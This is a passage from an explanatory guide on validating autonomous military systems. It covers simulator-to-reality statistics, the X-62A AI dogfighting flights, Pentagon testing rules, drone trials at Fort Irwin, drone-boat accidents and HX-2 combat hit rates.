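The table assumes unlimited simulated runs. For *k* additional simulated runs and *n* physical ones, *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces *r*² with *r*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*). At a correlation of 0.8, 100 additional simulated dives would make the 20 physical dives worth 43, and 20 additional dives would make them worth 29.

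Luo and colleagues tried the method on self-driving cars at intersections, measuring the distance to the nearest other vehicle. Simulated and physical results had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 physical episodes combined with simulation gave as precise an estimate as 807 physical episodes alone. With unlimited simulation, the same 138 would have matched over 13,000, so the gain was limited by having only 781 extra simulated episodes. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulator was almost no help. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs of simulated and physical runs to learn a better way of predicting the physical result, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, and its variance was only about 6 percent lower than with the 200 physical runs alone.

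This correlation differs from the one that Kadian and colleagues measured. They tested whether robots that did better in simulation also did better physically. This method tests whether the conditions that are harder for a single robot in simulation are also harder for it physically. A simulator could rank ten drones correctly and still be unable to predict which of one drone's dives will miss.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, show that the second kind of correlation can depend heavily on which conditions are tested. Their robot arm picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, from several starting positions. With four positions, one of them harder than the others, the correlation averaged 0.59. When they left out the hard position, it dropped to about −0.05. The simulation results reflected the difference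 between the hard position and the easy ones but did not predict what would go wrong among the easy ones. With 60 paired trials, their method reduced the number of physical trials needed by just over 20 percent when the hard position was included, but gave no reduction when it was left out. For another control program, with a correlation of 0.72, the reduction was about 25 percent.

The simple formula would have predicted savings of almost half at *r* = 0.72. Part of the shortfall arises because the correction fixes *b* at 1 instead of adjusting it. If the simulated and physical results vary equally, a fixed correction helps only when *r* is above 0.5. The rest arises because Badithela and colleagues calculate intervals that hold for small samples, whereas the simple formula assumes that testers already know *r*. With 20 pairs and a measured correlation of 0.8, the true value could easily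 be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92, so the 20 dives could be worth anywhere from 29 to 127. In a check against known answers, Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from the adjustable method could become less reliable with more simulated runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a similar correction, so the approach is spreading among robot researchers.

These methods don't help much with rare failures. Luo and colleagues point out that the methods estimate only average performance and that testers have to measure extreme cases separately. If all 20 dives hit the right vehicle, the physical results don't vary, so testers can't calculate a correlation. They can only use the 20 hits to rule out failure rates above 14 percent.

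### The X-62A: from simulated dogfights to real ones

The best-known attempt to move a learned military controller from simulation to a full-sized aircraft is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019. It aimed to build trust in combat autonomy, using dogfighting (close-range air combat) as the test problem. In a simulator in August 2020, the winning AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their matches. According to The Washington Times (2024), the AI had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The simulated matches were therefore an easier task than the real flights that followed.

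That task was to fly the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software could control it. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time. DARPA had planned to try the software on smaller aircraft first, but skipped that stage to save at least a year. In December 2022, the X-62A made 12 flights for ACE and a related programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Its opponents and weapons were simulated.

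DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, who reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not list. Shield AI, one of the companies whose software flew, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found the AI too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb linking its closing speed to its distance from the target, and engineers added this limit to the simulated training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety on later flights.

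Flights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then flew attacks and finally nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. According to Shield AI, the minimum altitude was 10,000 feet and the minimum separation 1,000 feet, and the engagement was called off if either limit was broken. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

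The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights were not 21 trials of the same system.

Outsiders also cannot calculate the reality gap. Before its software flew, Shield AI expected it to score kills in more than 90 percent of the simulated matches it began as the attacker, and to be killed in fewer than 10 percent of those it began as the defender. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to reveal how often the X-62A beat the F-16 in flight, explaining that the purpose had been to show that such software could be tested safely. The flights are good evidence for that, but much weaker evidence that a simulated win rate predicts a real one.

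They also left out some of the hardest parts of combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries at the time.

### Missile evasion and uncrewed aircraft in 2026

Engineers have since begun to fill some of these gaps. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes an AI that learned to evade missiles over billions of simulated missions and then flew more than 100 test points, or planned test conditions, on the X-62A. Engineers also adjusted the simulation to match the aircraft's behaviour in flight and sent out corrected software within hours. Students at the Air Force's test pilot school gave feedback on monitoring software that measures how closely the AI's flying reproduces its simulated performance,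 a measurement missing from the accounts of the 2023 flights. But Lockheed Martin's release reports "robust sim-to-real transfer" without giving the figures.

Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 an AI on the X-62A intercepted an airborne target using live data from an infrared sensor. Earlier opponents had often existed only in software, so this test included real sensor errors that those lacked. The school also tested stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, and planned to add a radar.

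Results from the X-62A are meant to inform the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. By February 2026 one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, had flown with an inert air-to-air missile. The Aviationist describes tasks for the first generation that are simpler than dogfighting, such as taxiing, taking off, patrolling between preset waypoints, releasing a weapon and landing. Evading missiles is a task for later versions. A successful flight shows that the aircraft could perform its tasks that day, but it doesn't measure how well the simulator predicted its performance.

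The X-62A is a surrogate platform, an aircraft that stands in for the one the Air Force will field. The guidebook recommends testing first on simple stand-ins, which can be as cheap as a foam hobby aircraft, then on small drones, then on the X-62A, and only then on the final aircraft. It also warns that a stand-in may differ too much from the final aircraft for the results to apply. The X-62A can imitate how some other aircraft handle, but testers would still need matched trials on the Fury itself to validate a Fury simulator.

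### Live, virtual and constructive testing

The X-62A's first flights combined a real aircraft with simulated opponents. Testers call this live, virtual and constructive testing. In the live part, real people operate real systems. In the virtual part, real people operate simulated systems, such as a pilot in a flight simulator. In the constructive part, simulated people operate simulated systems.

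D'Amico describes a demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base in which two real drones searched for and tracked a simulated ground vehicle. The test involved real motors, wind and radio links, but nobody had to drive a vehicle beneath the drones. The test system also monitored the drones for dangerous behaviour, such as flying too low or too close to another aircraft, and could intervene to stop it. The guidebook suggests starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live parts as the system matures.

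When the target vehicle is simulated, the drone's camera cannot see it, so the test software must either give the drone the vehicle's position or insert an artificial vehicle into the camera's pictures. The first method bypasses the recogniser, and the second tests it only on images the simulator can draw. An army could run hundreds of these tests and learn a great deal about how its drone flies, but nothing about how it recognises a real tractor.

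Mixed tests are most valuable for situations that are too dangerous or too expensive to stage. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, credits a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment with making an adequate test of the F-35 fighter possible, because it could present a denser set of threats than anyone could assemble in open air. This also limits how well the simulator can be validated, because testers can compare it with real flights against only a few threats and have to assume that the results would still match against many.

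### Taking a simulator to a new theatre

A simulator can also match its trials because its errors cancel out. Suppose engineers adjust the drone's flight model until it agrees exactly with the boundary trials near sea level, where the drone flies at 20 metres a second. The real drone takes half a second to react and then needs 30 metres to turn, but the model reacts too slowly and turns too tightly.

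The army then sends the drone to a high plateau, where the air is thinner, so it has to fly at 25 metres a second to stay up. The distance it covers while reacting grows in proportion to its speed, but the distance it needs to turn grows with the square of its speed.

| | Reaction | Turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drone, 20 m/s | 10 m | 30 m | 40 m |
| Simulator, 20 m/s | 20 m | 20 m | 40 m |
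| Real drone, 25 m/s | 12.5 m | 46.9 m | 59.4 m |
| Simulator, 25 m/s | 25 m | 31.3 m | 56.3 m |

The error has grown from zero to about 3.1 metres, which is outside the tolerance. Trials at several speeds would have revealed it, as would separate measurements of the reaction time and the turn, but more trials near sea level at the same speed would not. This is a good reason to validate the parts of a simulator as well as its final output.

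Each time engineers retune a simulator, they risk making it match only the trials they tuned it on. Kadian and colleagues fitted their simulator to one room with cardboard boxes, and Lockheed Martin's engineers fitted theirs to flights of one aircraft. Testers can guard against this by setting some trials aside during tuning and predicting their results afterwards. Before a move to a new theatre, they can freeze the simulator, write down its predictions for a few flights there, and then make the flights. If the differences exceed the tolerance, the simulator's earlier results don't apply there until engineers have explained them.

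To compare simulations with physical trials, testers need data from the theatre and access to the simulator, and they may have neither. DOT&E considers theatre data crucial for keeping complex simulations valid and wants engineers to build weapons that can record it. The guidebook recommends that the government own the simulators, so that contractors do not control the evidence about their own products, and warns that contractors' intellectual property can keep testers from using the real software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the policies covering most of the Pentagon's weapons spending mostly did not require that testers have access to digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of the systems being tested. A month before GAO published the report, the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce its oversight of testing.

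## Operational tests and combat records

Operational tests, in which ordinary users try a weapon in realistic conditions, routinely reveal new failure modes, according to DOT&E. Combat adds an enemy who is really trying to defeat the weapon, but nobody controls the conditions, and much of the evidence is lost.

### How an operational test differs from a demonstration

In July 2026 reporters at Fort Irwin, an Army training centre in California's Mojave Desert, watched a scout fly a small attack drone several hundred yards in a two-minute flight. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) treats the flight as a customary show for the public and draws much more from the soldiers' accounts of using drones in the exercise. In a demonstration, the organisers choose the time and the route, no opponent interferes, and usually nobody has said in advance what would count as a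 failure.

An operational test of the drone in the earlier example would use soldiers from an ordinary unit who have had only the training other units will get. The drones would come from the production line, because a hand-built prototype may have a better camera or newer batteries. Other soldiers would play the enemy, hiding their vehicles and jamming the radio link without telling the operators how.

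Evaluators would also choose their measures before the first flight, such as the share of armoured vehicles the drone attacks and the number of attacks on anything else. If a mediocre drone has a 5 percent chance of looking excellent by luck on each of 20 unrelated measures, it has a 64 percent chance of looking excellent on at least one. If the measures were not chosen in advance, whoever writes the report can lead with that one. For the same reason, the evaluators should work for neither the contractor nor the office buying the drone.

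Real trials often meet only some of these conditions. According to Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya*, British soldiers operated the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, for 18 days without direct support from the developer. The operators were therefore typical users, but the account came from a Helsing employee who had worked alongside them.

### What the Pentagon's 2024 manual requires

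*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the Department of Defense's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational tests and live-fire tests, which examine how well a weapon destroys its targets and survives attack. For a learned component, it distinguishes four sets of data.

| Data set | Purpose | Developers can see it |
|---|---|---|
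| Training | Teach the network | Yes |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure the trained network | Yes |
| Independent test | Judge performance in operational conditions | No |

"Validation" has its machine-learning meaning here, not its usual one in weapons testing.

Developers may draw the first three sets from the same source, so for the example drone all three could contain the same misleading link between soil and vehicle. The independent set is more likely to expose this link. It must represent operational conditions, share no examples with the other sets, and include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs. The manual also calls for expanding it over time. However, the manual suggests building the set from existing defence planning scenarios, which might specify the enemy's tanks and the month of the invasion but omit the farm work done that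 month.

Testers also have to examine the network inside the complete weapon. Engineers often compress a network to fit a drone's small processor, and this can change its outputs, so a score from a laboratory computer may not apply to the drone. Evaluators have to find out whether users can predict the system's behavior and whether they notice and react when it is unexpected. Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI, such as corrupting its training data or altering its inputs to cause errors.

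The Department of Defense requires program managers to give testers access to an autonomous weapon's training data and technical specifications. It also requires a plan for monitoring the weapon after fielding and criteria for when to retest it. Testers have to support ways of raising an alarm, disengaging the weapon or returning to an earlier software version if it performs poorly.

The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no pass mark. It leaves evaluators to define when testing is adequate, for example by measuring how closely the test data match the conditions of use. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until methods for testing them mature. The AI pilots that flew the X-62A learned to dogfight through reinforcement learning, so the manual does not cover some of the most autonomous military software.

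### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

The US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest such experiment so far, at Fort Irwin from 20 to 29 July 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that nearly 10,000 troops from five countries took part, with more than 90 technologies. The Army was mainly interested in a prototype command network. Before the exercise, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry told Breaking Defense (2026) that the temperature had reached 106°F (41°C) and that this changed anything one does with electronics.

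The opponent was the regiment based at Fort Irwin that plays the enemy for visiting units. It was free to choose its own tactics and used jammers. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that jamming distorted the video until the drones flew higher. Ridges blocked the radio link, and scouts sometimes had to carry an antenna up a hill to restore it, which could expose their position.

The Bolt-M, a small attack drone from the American company Anduril, overheated if it stayed in the air too long. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew it, had to keep it moving as it searched for targets. Anduril acknowledged the problem and promised changes to hardware, software and procedures. A Wall Street Journal report, retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), adds that the company had already tested the drone in heat and cold. Those tests evidently did not reproduce some important field conditions,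 which may have included direct sun, dust or long hovering.

The soldiers also found that the weight they could carry limited how long they could fly, which a heat chamber test would not reveal. One team became exhausted trying to carry a different drone, the Neros Archer, to an observation post with its case and 11 batteries, and settled on two batteries. A plan that assumed 11 batteries would overestimate that team's flying time by a factor of more than five.

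Some of the disappointing figures are poor measures of what the drones can do. Anduril lists the Bolt-M's range as more than 12 miles, and Bennett had flown it less than half that distance. But the soldiers shared the airspace with other aircraft and had only short periods to fly, so they chose to make more flights over shorter distances.

The exercise hardly tested autonomy. According to 凤凰网, soldiers limited flights to half the drones' maximum endurance and flew without full autonomy or any AI assistance. DefenseScoop differs slightly, reporting that some drones could track a target automatically or return after losing contact, and that software let one person fly three at once. In both accounts, people chose the targets. Bennett and the scouts identified vehicles from the video, and the military required a person to take part in each of the Bolt-M's AI-enabled decisions. The flights therefore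 provide evidence about batteries, radios and motors, but almost none about whether a drone can tell a tractor from a tank on its own.

One event that might have shown more ended early when a swarm of five small drones had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior Army officers had entered the same airspace. The officers therefore missed the event. An Army spokesperson said the exercise was meant to let particular units try drones in local fights, not to fill the sky with autonomous weapons.

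| Feature of an operational test | Drones at Fort Irwin |
|---|---|
| Typical users | Yes, though one maker says they had little training |
| Production-like equipment | Mixed, with some prototypes and some old drones |
| Active opponent | Yes, including jamming |
| Measures fixed beforehand | None published for the drones |
| Independent evaluators | Present, but focused on the command network |

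The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage without them. This made the trial more realistic but also made failures harder to explain. A soldier told DefenseScoop that Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 took up to ten minutes to assemble and had a 30-second delay. Teledyne's spokesperson called the delay "suspect" and said the operators had very little training. Another company's drone took ten minutes to get off the ground. The company's founder, Shawn Theiss, said it normally needs no more than three, and pointed to possible gaps in training, another firm's radio parts and the age of the batteries, since the drones were more than three years old.

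These explanations may be correct, but untrained soldiers, old batteries and other firms' radios are also common in war. An evaluator deciding whether to buy the drone should therefore count the delay, whatever caused it, but an engineer needs to know the cause to repair the drone. The Army's test command looked for causes, mainly for the network, by comparing soldiers' reports with digital logs. Senior leaders declared the exercise a success on the day it ended, but the test command was still working on its results two weeks later, when DefenseScoop published its article.

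### Crashes in the air and collisions at sea

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to show what the Pentagon's leading drone boats could do. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The towing boat's captain went into the water and was rescued.

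A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Testing each program separately could easily miss such a communication defect. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software, but did not answer questions about why. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The two boat builders declined to comment.

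A third failure occurred in May 2025, when 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and idled, according to an extract from The Wall Street Journal in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Crews spent the night towing them to shore. Thirty idle boats are a hazard to every other vessel in the exercise, though idling can be a sensible response to a fault for a single boat on an empty sea. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril said engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed.

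In November 2025, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet. Anduril called such incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The company also said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results from those hours, and Reuters could not find out how many test flights had failed.

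More flights allow a more precise estimate of the failure rate. Two crashes in 300 comparable flights would rule out a rate above about 2 percent, with 95 percent confidence, while two crashes in ten would leave rates as high as 50 percent possible. Constant software updates make it hard to collect 300 comparable flights.

Anduril's main defence is that it tests to find failures. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the company's published reply, which describes thousands of tests a year by more than 200 engineers. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that bad publicity comes with disrupting an industry. The testing argument is a good one for developmental tests, where a company with no failures is probably not testing hard enough. It is weaker for a drone that the company had already described as battle-ready and sent to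 a war. The reply's favourable figures are as hard to interpret as the crashes. For instance, Anduril says soldiers with its Ghost X reconnaissance drone performed "300 percent more effectively" than units without it, but "effectively" could mean many things.

A poor result can also go out of date quickly. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Virtus, an attack drone from the German company Stark, scored no legitimate hits in four attempts in British and German trials reported in October 2025. In Kenya, according to The Jerusalem Post, it missed both times and one battery caught fire on impact. By December the German military reported hit probabilities above 90 percent. A drone with a 90 percent hit rate would miss all four attempts only once in 10,000 sets of four, so either the drone had changed or the later test was easier.

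Stark replied that progress comes from testing often and learning quickly, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. Rapid improvement is plausible, but to confirm it, an evaluator would need either the number of shots in December and a description of the targets, or a repeat of the October trials with the December drone.

### Helsing's HX-2 in trials and in Ukraine

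The HX-2 has the most informative public record of any AI-guided drone with results from both trials and the front. In a statement quoted by Kyiv Post, Helsing predicted that the drone's test performance would "translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield", even under jamming. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* gives the company's account of its tests in three countries, and Razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* covers a 2026 exercise. The figures from Ukraine come from Militarnyi's *WELT*, which relays an earlier Bloomberg investigation and a Ukrainian document obtained by the German newspaper WELT.

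| Where | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Britain, Kenya | Hit rate "very close to or of 100%" | Maker's claim, without counts |
| Lithuania | 15 hits on 17 targets (88%) | Press report of an exercise |
| Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 cases (36%) | Ukrainian document reported by WELT |
| Ukraine | 25% of drones able to launch | Bloomberg's report, disputed by Helsing |

With so few shots, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent in Ukraine and from about 64 to 99 percent in Lithuania. Still, if the drone's true hit rate were the same in both places, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Hitting targets was probably harder in Ukraine, but these figures can't show why.

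WELT's investigation attributes the misses mostly to the drone and its controls rather than to Russian air defence, citing unstable video, limited ability to find targets and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that, according to an internal German presentation from November 2025, the drones tested in Ukraine lacked some of the promised AI functions. The planned functions included finding targets visually, navigating in mid-flight and guiding the final approach. The five hits in 14 cases may therefore reflect the performance of a partly manual drone, and they cannot show how well the full AI guidance works.

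The launch figure matters because a hit rate usually leaves out drones that never reach the target. If 25 of every 100 drones launch and 36 percent of those hit, a unit gets nine hits from 100 drones. If 90 launch, it gets about 32. The two Ukrainian figures may not come from the same flights, so nine is only an illustration. Testers should ask whether a hit rate is a percentage of the drones issued, the drones launched or the drones that reached the target area.

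Helsing rejects much of the criticism. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), the company denies a high failure rate at take-off, calls the first flights' documented hit rate encouraging, and says it is too early to draw conclusions about performance at the front. Helsing (2026) adds that the unit that tested the HX-2 asked for over 1,000 more. The German defence ministry said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the critical presentation. The unit's request is evidence that soldiers find the weapon useful, but an army short of weapons might want even a drone that hits one time in three.

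DW reporters later watched a Ukrainian crew prepare an HX-2 and saw problems connecting and launching it. The crew had chosen the flight day carefully, which shows that even front-line results can come from easier conditions than average. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting them to constantly changing enemy jamming. The company did not answer a question about the current hit rate.

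Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones, but according to a person quoted by Reuters, the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt their flights. Razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they often lost contact and failed to hit targets. Anduril says its drones struck many valuable Russian targets. Both accounts can be true, because drones that hit many targets may also have missed often.

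In its published reply, Anduril estimated that many drones had a hit rate of only 10 to 15 percent under heavy jamming early in the war. The estimate is for drones in general, comes without counts, and supports the company's argument that everyone was struggling.

AI guidance could help with jamming, because a drone that recognises its target can finish the attack after losing contact with its operator. But the software, not the operator, must then identify the target, at a time when nobody can correct it. Steckler (2026) finds in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that drones still need significant involvement from pilots. Most combat records therefore describe a person and a machine together, so an army that removed the person could not assume the hit rate would stay the same.

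### What combat records reveal and what they leave out

Combat shows how a weapon is actually used and under what conditions, including ones nobody thought to test. It also shows how enemies respond. Soldiers playing the enemy at Fort Irwin could jam a drone for ten days, but Russian units have had years to study Ukrainian drones and change their methods.

A drone that misses usually leaves less evidence than one that hits. Suppose an army launches 100 drones. In 60 attacks the video lasts until the end and shows 45 hits and 15 misses, a hit rate of 75 percent. The other 40 lose contact. If all of those hit, the true rate is 85 percent, and if none do, it is 45 percent. A rate near the lower end is more likely if jamming both cuts the video and spoils the attack. Launching more drones will not narrow the range if the same share loses contact.

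Selective reporting distorts the figures too. If the true hit rate is 30 percent, and units report 90 percent of their hits but only 40 percent of their misses, their reports will show 27 hits and 28 misses for every 100 attacks, an apparent hit rate of 49 percent. Units have reasons to report hits more often than misses, since a video of a burning tank is more satisfying to share than one of an empty field. Makers and governments also choose what to publish. Ukraine's armed forces told Reuters that information on the effectiveness of weapons is restricted.

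For an autonomous weapon, the hardest problem is finding out what it hit. In the earlier farming example, the drone attacked 19 armoured vehicles and about 20 tractors. Its log would record about 39 attacks on armoured vehicles, because the recogniser that mistook the tractors for armoured vehicles also supplied the log's labels. The log would also omit the armoured vehicle that the drone ignored.

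Someone else has to identify the targets, using a second drone, a satellite picture or a visit to the site. At Fort Irwin, soldiers sometimes launched one drone to find a target and another to destroy it. If the first drone stays to film the result, its footage survives the explosion, though a jammer that cuts contact with the attacking drone may also cut contact with the one filming.

Finally, the weapon keeps changing. Reuters quotes Anduril as saying that its teams push software updates in real time. If the 14 HX-2 cases had covered three software versions, each version would have had only about five cases, and an average over all 14 might not reflect how the current version performs. Every record needs to state the exact version of the software and model weights.

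### Noticing that conditions have changed

The example drone has to send its records before it attacks. A useful record would include the software version, the time and place, a still picture, the recogniser's score and the state of the radio link. Jamming may block even this, so the drone should send the picture as soon as it finds a possible target instead of waiting until it dives.

The Department of Defense manual tells testers to enable timely detection of data drift, which is distribution shift that develops after a system is fielded. It doesn't prescribe a method, but a simple one is to compare pictures from the field with those from the tests. Engineers could measure the average colour of each test picture and choose a range that contains 95 percent of them. If nothing has changed, about five in every 100 field pictures should fall outside that range. If 15 do, chance is a poor explanation,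 because 15 or more would fall outside it in fewer than one in 7,000 samples of 100.

Pictures of brown fields in October would soon set off this alarm, even though nobody had guessed that soil affected the recogniser. The engineers would need pictures from different places, because 100 frames of the same field give little more information than one. They should also collect the pictures on scouting flights, because the unit would probably have attacked a farmer long before it had pictures from 100 attacks.

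The alarm shows that the pictures have changed, but not that the recogniser is making more mistakes. The average colour would also change at sunset, perhaps harmlessly, and an enemy could put a misleading pattern on a lorry without altering it. Monitoring the recogniser's scores as well would catch some changes, but would miss a tractor that gets a high score, such as 0.93, as an armoured vehicle. When an alarm sounds, somebody should therefore identify the vehicles in a small random sample of new pictures, and the army should use the drone only for scouting until the results are in.

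Going back to an earlier software version, as the manual suggests, works when an update has caused the problem. It would not help with the tractor, because every version of the recogniser so far has had the same defect.

### Testing again after an update

After the contractor retrains the recogniser, testers can run the old and new versions on the same stored pictures. This is called differential testing, and it is one of the methods the manual recommends. If the two versions disagree on whether to attack in 40 of 2,000 pictures, testers need to identify the vehicles in only those 40 to find out which version is more accurate, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong.

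If the new version is right in 30 cases and the old one in ten, accuracy has risen by one percentage point. The testers should still look at the ten new mistakes. If in all ten the new version mistook a tank in a ploughed field for a tractor, the update has replaced one soil defect with another. The 1,960 pictures on which the versions agree could contain mistakes that both make, so the comparison measures the improvement but not the overall error rate.

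Testers need to withhold some field pictures from the contractor for testing. These pictures are rare, and any reserved for testing can't be used for training, so an army with only 20 pictures of tractors in October has to decide how many to set aside.

If updates arrive weekly, testers cannot repeat every test after each one. The manual requires test plans to explain how changes in the system relate to earlier testing. An old result still applies if nothing that affected it has changed. For the drone, decisions about which tests to repeat might look like this.

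| Change | Results that probably still apply | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New recogniser weights | Range, wind limits, boundary code | Recognition of every vehicle on every background, and some complete attacks |
| New battery | Recognition on stored pictures | Endurance, heat, weight and turning distance |
| New camera | Boundary code | Recognition and aim |
| New enemy jamming | Recognition on stored pictures, heat limits | Radio link, navigation and behaviour after losing contact |
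| New region | Proofs about the boundary code | Recognition, flight performance, radio range |

Parts of a weapon affect one another in ways that engineers may not expect. A larger network in the recogniser makes the processor work harder, which produces heat and can delay the command to turn at the boundary. Changing the recogniser could therefore invalidate results from heat and boundary tests that seemed unrelated. After each update, testers can check for this by measuring a few simple quantities, such as processor temperature and reaction time, and repeating the related tests if any of them has changed.

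## How the evidence is combined in a decision to field

Suppose the contractor has retrained the drone's recogniser on tractors in ploughed fields, and the army wants to use the drone in the same farming region next October. By now the testers have a proof about the boundary code, matched sets of real and simulated flights, and labelled pictures from the region. Somebody has to decide whether this evidence is enough to field the drone.

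### An assurance case for the drone

An assurance case starts with a claim more specific than "the drone is safe", so that evidence could show it to be false. For example, the army might claim that in this region in October, in daylight and in winds of up to 8 metres a second, fewer than one mission in 1,000 will end in an unintended engagement. Engineers then divide the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

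| Question | Sub-claim | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden defects | The boundary code never lets the drone leave its area | A proof covering every position, and simulated missions across the Greenwich meridian | Whether the receiver reports the right position under jamming |
| Hidden defects | The recogniser rarely picks a civilian vehicle | 299 clean flights over tractors on ploughed soil, and 1,000 over other scenes | Triggers nobody has thought of |
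| Carry-over to the field | The drone flies as the simulator predicts | 20 paired trials, within the 3-metre tolerance | Altitudes well above sea level |
| Carry-over to the field | The recogniser works as well in use as in the tests | A labelled random sample of pictures from the region | New camouflage, and weather that the sample missed |

On the recognition flights the drone carried no warhead and recorded what it would have attacked. As before, assume that each mission brings one situation, and that one situation in 20 is a tractor on ploughed soil. By the formula for failure-free runs, 299 clean flights limit the failure rate for those tractors to 1 percent, and 1,000 clean flights limit it to 0.3 percent for everything else. The limit for the whole mission is

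0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.3% = 0.335%

or about one mission in 300. Each of the two limits holds with 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent.

The evidence therefore supports a claim about three times weaker than the one the army wanted. Most of the shortfall comes from the ordinary scenes, although all the concern was about the tractors. To support a claim of one in 1,000, the testers would need about 5,700 clean flights over ordinary scenes.

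The weakest sub-claim is that the recogniser works as well in use as in the tests, and more flights would not strengthen it. The limit holds only while next October's scenes resemble those in the tests, and an enemy can change the scenes in an afternoon with paint and netting. Officials should see this weakness stated next to the claim, because a figure like one in 300 looks more certain than the assumption it depends on.

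A well-organised argument can also keep the people who wrote it from noticing a defect. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the safety case had missed the danger and had assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway. One precaution is to pay someone outside the programme to argue that the claim is false.

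### When two kinds of evidence disagree

Suppose that at an earlier stage the testers had made only 60 flights over tractors on ploughed soil, all of them clean. An inspection tool, used on the same weights to find what raises the "armoured vehicle" score, still produced a brown, furrowed texture. The flights suggested that retraining had removed the soil defect, but the tool's output suggested that it had not.

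Averaging the two results would make no sense. The evaluator should ask how probable each result would be if the defect were still there, and how probable if it were gone. If a defective recogniser attacks 5 percent of these tractors, it would pass 60 flights with a probability of 0.95^60, or 0.046. A sound one would certainly pass. Suppose that the tool produces the brown texture for 80 percent of defective recognisers and for 40 percent of sound ones. Starting from even odds,

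odds of a defect = 1 × (0.046 / 1) × (0.8 / 0.4) = 0.092

which is a probability of about 8 percent. The flights win easily.

But the calculation assumes that any tractor on ploughed soil could have triggered the defect. If all 60 flights took place at midday over dry ground, and the defect appears only over wet soil under a low sun, a defective drone would have been as likely to pass as a sound one. The flights then provide no evidence about whether the drone has the defect, and the probability of a defect is 67 percent.

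To choose between 8 and 67 percent, the testers need an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, such as flights at dawn after rain. If the drone picks out even one tractor at dawn, that settles the question, because no number of flights without a failure can disprove one that testers have seen and reproduced. If the army has to decide before anyone can make those flights, it should keep the drone away from ploughed fields.

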